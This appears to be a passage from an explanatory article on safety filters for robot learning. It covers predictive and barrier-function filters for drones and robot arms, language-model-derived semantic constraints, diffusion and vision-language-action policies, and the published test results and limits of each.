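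The clearest benefit of training with the filter is the near absence of violations during training. The highest return with the filter was 7% above that of ordinary training without a penalty but only 2% above that of the best ordinary policy, and each method's returns varied by about 14 points either way. The filtered policy with the highest return was less smooth than the best ordinary policy. With α = 10, the filtered policy matched the best ordinary policy's return and was slightly smoother.

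With α = 1, training with the filter passed a return of 200 after 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training without a penalty. But each step took five times as long because the computer had to solve the filter's optimisation problem, so in this fast simulator the whole process took about twice as long. The filter helps more where each step is already slow or risky, as on a real robot. In a more detailed simulator that also ran the drone's internal software, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

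The remaining 0.22% of violations occurred because the group deliberately softened the state constraints. The filter could exceed a limit, with a large penalty in its objective, when it found no plan that stayed within the limits. The solver therefore always returns a command, but at those moments the filter only discourages violations, like a Level I method in the group's survey. In the simulated tests after training, the filter prevented all violations.

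These policies also flew on a real Crazyflie, again five times each. The LQR flights had not tested learned policies. The best filter-trained policy scored 316.1 out of a possible 375 points, 20% more than ordinary training without a penalty (263.5) and 1.4% more than ordinary training with one (311.7). The penalized ordinary policy again had smoother commands than the filter-trained policy, with a rate of change of 143.8 against 199.9. The published results do not include a count of violations during these flights.

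The error bound was weaker here than in the earlier flights. The largest recorded prediction error was 0.1267, but the recordings contained many outliers, so the group used the mean error plus three standard deviations, 0.0515. The largest error was more than twice this bound. The proof of recursive feasibility therefore does not cover these flights, although they can still show that the filter works in practice.

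### Dependence on the filter

The α = 1 policy earned 214 points with the filter and 31 without it. The filter keeps bad commands from causing crashes during training, so a weak penalty does little to train the policy out of issuing them. Heavier penalties largely eliminated the drop in return, but every policy in the study still violated constraints without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept this dependence on the filter because they intend it to stay on. However, a filter failure could be worse for a policy trained this way than for one trained without a filter.

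The ordinary policies, by contrast, earned more reward without the filter than with it, because they had been trained without its corrections. Results like this have led many researchers to think that safety filters inevitably reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that safety filters do not reduce performance under ideal conditions.

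Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which passes every command that keeps the robot in the largest possible safe set and replaces every other command with a safe one. A policy that proposes only safe commands behaves the same with this filter as without it, and any other policy becomes safe once the filter corrects its commands. The best return under the filter is therefore the best return any safe policy could achieve. If training with the filter comes within ε of that return, the filtered policy is within ε of the best safe policy.

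The group's predictive filter is stricter than this. It rejects some commands that would have been safe, either because the real error is smaller than the bound or because the robot would need more than H steps to reach the terminal set. The best policy under such a filter may achieve a lower return than the best safe policy. The theorem also requires the same filter in training and in use. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead trained with M = 1 and tested with M = 2 to reduce chattering.

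The two papers also differ on penalties for corrections. With a perfect filter, a penalty should not lower the best achievable return, since an optimal policy can propose only safe commands and never incur it. In the drone simulation, the return fell from 214 to 202 as α rose from 1 to 100. These results are compatible because the theorem applies to the limit of successful training, while the simulation tested policies after a finite number of steps. The theorem also does not cover policies whose filter is later removed.

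Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks. One filter simulated each proposed command followed by a backup manoeuvre, and allowed the command only if the car could then reach a known safe state. It had no violations in five training runs per task. Another filter used a neural network's estimate of the safe set and allowed some violations. Policies trained with either filter ended up performing at least as well as the unfiltered baselines.

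### Noisy measurements and learned models

The filters above assume that the robot knows its state. In the group's drone flights, a motion capture system came close to providing it, but most robots have only partial and noisy measurements. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, combined a predictive filter with an observer, an algorithm that estimates the state from measurements. The observer also calculates a bound e on its own error:

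e_{k+1} = ρe_k + σ.

The factor ρ is below 1, so old errors shrink over time, while σ accounts for new disturbances and measurement noise. The filter adds this uncertainty to its tube and accepts a plan only if the constraints hold for every state the robot could be in, given the estimate.

The paper also gives a procedure for steps at which the filter finds no full-length plan. The filter then looks for a plan one step shorter, and the rest of the previous plan guarantees that one exists. If this continues until the horizon runs out, the robot has reached the terminal set and the known safe controller takes over. The procedure does not protect against disturbances larger than the assumed bound, because the previous plan is then unreliable.

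Brunke and colleagues tested the filter in one simulation of a mass-spring-damper system, with only the position measured. The unfiltered command soon violated the constraints, but the filter kept the system within them for all 60 steps. The chosen terminal set guaranteed a full-length plan at every step, so the example does not test the procedure for steps without such a plan.

Another line of work reduces computing time. In *Differentially Flat Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Hall, Greeff and Schoellig (2023) used differential flatness, a property of many robots in which a suitable output and its time derivatives determine the whole state and the command. For a drone, the output can be its position. The motion is exactly linear in these coordinates, which makes planning much faster. Translating the planned motion back into a real command is difficult because that step depends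 on the robot's true dynamics.

Hall and colleagues learned the translation with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation at each point. A planner chooses the motion. The filter then picks the command that should best produce it while respecting the motor limits and, with high probability, reducing the tracking error and keeping the next state within its limits. Unlike the other filters here, this one corrects the output of its own planner. In a simulation of a drone moving along a line, the method took 0.018 seconds per step, while a standard predictive controller with Gaussian processes took 0.29 seconds and tracked the target less accurately.

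This filter looks only one step ahead, so it has no recursive feasibility. When Hall and colleagues paired it with an LQR instead of the planner, the drone approached a position limit too fast and the filter could not find an allowed command. With the planner, which accounted for the limit in advance, the filter always found an allowed command.

In *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control*, Farger, Hall and Schoellig (2026) extended the method to robots with several commands and flew it on a Crazyflie. The extended method took 3.1 milliseconds per step in simulation, compared with 11.2 for the standard controller with Gaussian processes. The drone stayed within its limits and the filter found a command at every step, but there is still no proof that the filter will always find one. The stated probabilities also depend on how accurate the Gaussian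 processes' error estimates are. For one of the two learned outputs, only 86% of the test values in simulation were within two standard deviations of the prediction, compared with about 95% expected from a well-calibrated model. The flights used the same models, without training on data from the real drone.

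## Filters for robot arms that take account of what objects are

The filters described so far enforce limits that an engineer has written as conditions on position, speed or distance. A robot arm in a kitchen also needs rules that depend on what it is carrying and what is around it. It can safely carry a dry sponge above a laptop, but a cup of water might spill. A filter that uses only the objects' shapes allows both, because neither object touches the laptop.

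Schoellig's group calls such rules semantic constraints. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a barrier-function filter that gets these constraints from a language model. They tested it on a Franka FR3, a seven-joint arm, with commands from either a remote human operator or a learned policy.

### From camera images to joint velocities

Suppose the arm is holding a cup of water and a laptop lies on the table. To map the scene, the system first takes about 50 to 200 images with a depth camera. Software picks out the objects in each image and merges the views into one cloud of 3D points per object. A neural network that matches images with text then labels each cloud with the best-fitting category from a standard list.

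Next, the system queries a language model, GPT-4o, about the cup and each labelled object. For the laptop, the answers are that "above" is an unsafe position for the cup, and that the arm should move cautiously nearby and should not rotate the cup freely. The system repeats the queries about positions and takes the majority answer. It distinguishes 12 spatial relations, including "under" and "around".

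To turn "above" into geometry, the software copies the laptop's points, raises the copy beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth closed shape around both sets. The shape is a superquadric, a family that includes ellipsoids and rounded boxes. In coordinates X, Y and Z centred on the shape, its equation uses

g = ((X/a)^(2/ε₂) + (Y/b)^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + (Z/c)^(2/ε₁),

where a, b and c set the size and ε₁ and ε₂ set how box-like the shape is. Because g is 1 on the surface and larger outside, h = g − 1 can serve as a CBF.

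The filter's command u is the set of joint velocities. A matrix J(q), which depends on the joint angles q, converts them into the velocity of the gripper, so

dh/dt = ∇h·J(q)u.

This is linear in u, so the filter can use the same kind of quadratic program as before. More CBFs prevent collisions with objects, collisions between parts of the arm, and violations of the joint limits. The filter solves the program 45 times per second.

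Caution changes how fast the gripper may approach a forbidden region, but not where the region is. In one test, the group used the class-K function h² for normal motion and h²/4 for cautious motion. When the margin h was 0.2, it could shrink at a rate of up to 0.04 normally and 0.01 with caution.

The rotation rule is weaker than the spatial rules. Brunke and colleagues penalize rotation in the program's objective instead of imposing a limit, which makes the program more likely to have a solution. The penalty cut the gripper's median rotation speed by 75%, but it does not guarantee that the cup stays upright.

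### Tests of the rules and the filter

The group first tested the language model on a set of more than 50 semantic constraints with known correct answers. When one prompt asked for all the rules at once, 29% of the rules the model gave were correct (precision), and it found 78% of the correct rules (recall). Using a separate prompt for each possible rule raised precision to 60% and recall to 99%. The remaining errors were mostly unnecessary rules, which restrict the robot but do not endanger anything.

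To test the filter itself, people steered the arm through eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each, which gave 40 trajectories per method. The table shows the average share of time steps in which the arm violated at least one constraint.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.37% | 64.98% | 0% |
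| Laptop and books | Nothing | 36.29% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.21% | 51.33% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.40% | 41.90% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Cup of water | 28.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50.33% | 49.89% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.07% | 30.85% | 0% |

The geometric filter did badly with candles and water because it had no rules about them. The comparison therefore shows that the semantic filter can enforce its extra rules on a real arm. The project page of *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* shows a more cluttered scene with 17 objects, in which the arm carried a sponge over the laptop but moved the cup slowly around it.

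The group also tested the filter on diffusion policies in a kitchen. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes noise from them in steps until they form a sequence of actions like those in its training demonstrations. In five transport tasks, the filter stopped the arm from taking unsafe actions such as putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

A small study suggests that the filter could also help people record demonstrations. People moving bottles by remote control completed 132 transports per hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time in violation fell from 5% to zero. Policies learned from such recordings would be trained on fewer unsafe examples, although the group did not train any to test this.

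### Errors in the stated rules

Brunke and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, their work is the first to integrate semantics and robot control with formal safety guarantees. The guarantee applies to the functions h that the system generates, and the group counted violations against those same functions. If the language model had overlooked the danger of holding water above a laptop, the arm could have carried the cup over the laptop and the table would still show 0% violations.

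The 99% recall is the best available evidence on how often this would happen. But the group adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on validation data, so recall could be lower in an unfamiliar kitchen. The figure also does not cover errors in the map, such as a wrong label or an incomplete point cloud, which would produce a wrong h too.

Two further assumptions make the mathematics much easier: objects stay still unless the robot moves them, and the filter controls the joint velocities directly. Under these assumptions, zero velocity gives dh/dt = 0 for every constraint and satisfies the CBF condition inside the safe set, so the program always has a solution there, which is to stop. The first assumption fails if, for example, a person pushes the laptop towards the cup, because h can then fall even while the arm stands still. The second is an approximation, because a real arm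 has momentum and cannot stop instantly, so the guarantee depends on how closely the low-level controller follows the commanded velocities.

### Constraints inside a diffusion policy

A filter that corrects a diffusion policy's finished plan can turn it into one that no longer completes the task. Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig (2024), in *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints*, instead apply the constraints while the policy is still forming the plan. Let τₖ be the plan with k noise-removal steps left. The next version is

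τₖ₋₁ = Π(μ(τₖ) + σₖε),

where μ is the network's less noisy plan, σₖε is the random noise that diffusion models add at each step, and Π replaces the result with the nearest plan that meets the constraints and obeys the nominal model. After each correction except the last, the network can pull the plan back towards the goal.

The method allows for model error by keeping every predicted state at least γ inside the limits, where γ is the largest error assumed for one step. The safety theorem assumes that a suitable plan always exists. The group's predictive filters include a terminal set that makes it possible to prove this, but the diffusion method has no terminal set.

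Römer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pass six obstacles and also avoid new forbidden areas. The policy had learned from 96 demonstrations, at most about 10% of which happened to avoid the new areas. These are the shares of runs that reached the goal without violating a constraint:

| Method | Without margin γ | With margin γ |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties that steer the plan away from forbidden areas | 9% | 13% |
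| One correction of the finished plan | 32% | 96% |
| Correction at every step, ignoring the robot's motion | 7% | 7% |
| Correction at every step, with the nominal model | 49% | 98% |

The unmodified policy reached 7%. Most of the improvement came from combining a model with the margin, since a single correction at the end was nearly as safe as the full method. Correcting at every step mainly saved time, reducing the arm's average from 79 steps to 69. Römer and colleagues estimated γ from 100 runs without the new constraints, so γ is not a proven bound. The method took about 80 milliseconds per action on a powerful workstation and has not yet controlled a real robot in published tests.

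### Braking without leaving the path

A policy learned from human demonstrations can behave unpredictably after a filter pushes the arm sideways, because demonstrators rarely show what to do from such positions. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) therefore built a filter that slows or stops the arm but never moves it off the policy's path. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not give it unfamiliar inputs.

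The filter turns each batch of planned actions into a smooth motion and can check it 1,000 times per second. Each check covers a short piece of the motion followed by a stop along the same path. The filter calculates the full region that the arm could occupy during that time and the full region that a nearby person could occupy, given limits on the person's speed and acceleration and on measurement errors. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm continues, and otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed. For tasks that require contact, the filter can instead allow a collision if the arm's kinetic energy is below a threshold for pain and injury.

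In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the policy completed 69% of runs with this filter when no contact was allowed in motion, and 72% when gentle contact was allowed. With a CBF filter, it completed 4%. Without a filter, and using a different low-level controller, it completed 91%. The group also tested the method on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed someone with a fork. Its success rate was 37% higher than that of a reactive filter. Braking cannot get the arm past an obstacle that stays on its path, so the robot may remain safe but never finish the task.

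### Warnings about likely failure

The group has also worked on recognising when a policy is about to fail. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combine a measure of how unfamiliar the robot's recent observations are with a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. An unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure, so the method looks for both signals together.

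The method needs no examples of failures, and in the group's tests it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. The tests covered only policies trained for a single task. The method gives a warning but does not calculate a safe command, and no theorem rules out a confident policy doing something dangerous in a familiar scene.

In November 2026, the Technical University of Munich announced a robot from Römer and Schoellig that stops and waits for help when it is uncertain. It uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot actions. According to *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a press release carried by the news service idw, when the robot stops, a researcher demonstrates the difficult movement and the system trains on it, which reduces the training needed by up to 20%.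 Each new skill goes into a separate add-on to the model so that it does not overwrite older ones. The method also depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and it is safe only where stopping does not cause harm.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

Other groups have added barrier filters to VLA models. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AEGIS, in which a vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to be in the way. Software fits an ellipsoid around that object and another around the gripper, and a quadratic program keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

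They tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated episodes with π0.5, a widely used VLA model. The filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.69% to 77.85%. It also raised task success from 50.88% to 68.13%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked obstacles onto the objects it needed.

Hu and colleagues counted a collision whenever an obstacle moved, whether or not the filter's h had become negative. This test is stricter than the one for the semantic filter. In the runs they plotted, h never became negative, yet collisions occurred in about 22% of all episodes. They attribute the collisions to wrongly identified obstacles, ellipsoids that were too small, and parts of the arm other than the gripper, which the filter does not protect. Their theorem assumes that the first two errors do not occur, and it covers only the gripper.

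AEGIS identifies the obstacle once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a filter that updates the obstacles at every step without using a second large model. They found that one attention head, a small component of π0.5, reliably focuses on the object the arm is about to approach. The filter treats every other object as an obstacle and tracks its position 20 times per second. The table compares this filter with one that receives the exact position of one obstacle at the start and never updates it, in simulations where the obstacle moved.

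| Task group | Collisions, fixed obstacle | Collisions, attention-guided | Safe success, fixed obstacle | Safe success, attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 62.0% | 29.0% | 34.0% | 54.5% |
| Object | 50.0% | 14.0% | 40.0% | 70.5% |
| Goal | 90.5% | 30.5% | 9.5% | 63.5% |
| Long | 80.5% | 34.0% | 18.5% | 34.5% |

With stationary obstacles, the attention-guided filter usually performed about as well as the fixed one but sometimes did clearly worse. In one set of long tasks, it collided in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 14.0% for the fixed filter. Park and colleagues simplified the barrier condition and call the result a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate. Like AEGIS, the attention-guided filter protects only the gripper.

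### Safe actions that lead to failure

Hu and colleagues also saw robots avoid an obstacle and then fail the task, because the detour had taken them to positions missing from the training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues, including Schoellig and Römer, address this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) by changing the demonstrations. People complete the task along different paths, with or without obstacles to avoid, instead of repeating the same direct movement. The filter operates only after training.

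On a real arm, the team tested two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle always in the way. The team trained every version of a model on the same number of demonstrations. Without a filter, the versions trained on direct movements collided in every run. With a filter, they had no collisions, but π0.5 completed only 5% of runs and GR00T N1.5 only 40%. Training on varied paths without obstacles raised these rates to between 65% and 75%, and training on different ways around an obstacle raised them to between 75% and 90%.

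The filter was still necessary despite the varied data. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and in only 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem it calls a safe dead end, where an action passes every immediate safety check but leaves the policy with no chance of completing the task safely. A CBF certificate does not rule this out, since a robot that stands still forever can satisfy it. Broader training can help because a dead end for one policy may not be one for another.

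When a warning sign appears, their method compares several of the policy's possible actions, partly by estimating which ones leave a safe way to finish. In six simulated settings, it reduced a measure of accumulated safety violations by 1.9% to 57.5%, while task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. The method gives no guarantee, and it misses dead ends that trigger no warning.

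In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) found that choosing between actions was harder for neural networks than detecting danger. Bolla trained the networks to predict whether an action would break a safety rule in simulation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored up to 0.864 at detecting dangerous situations, but a network that wasn't given the proposed action did just as well. When ranking 16 possible actions in the same situation, the networks scored only 0.551 to 0.560.

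Bolla then replaced the networks with an exact copy of the simulator and used it to test each action in advance. This raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the two main benchmarks. On one set of tasks, a median error of about 3 millimetres in the objects' positions removed 70% of the gain. Even with exact positions, when the policy's first choice on those tasks was unsafe, all 64 sampled actions were unsafe in 43% of cases. The filter then tried simple fallback movements such as lifting the arm. For π0.5, using these movements without ranking the policy's other actions achieved most of the improvement.
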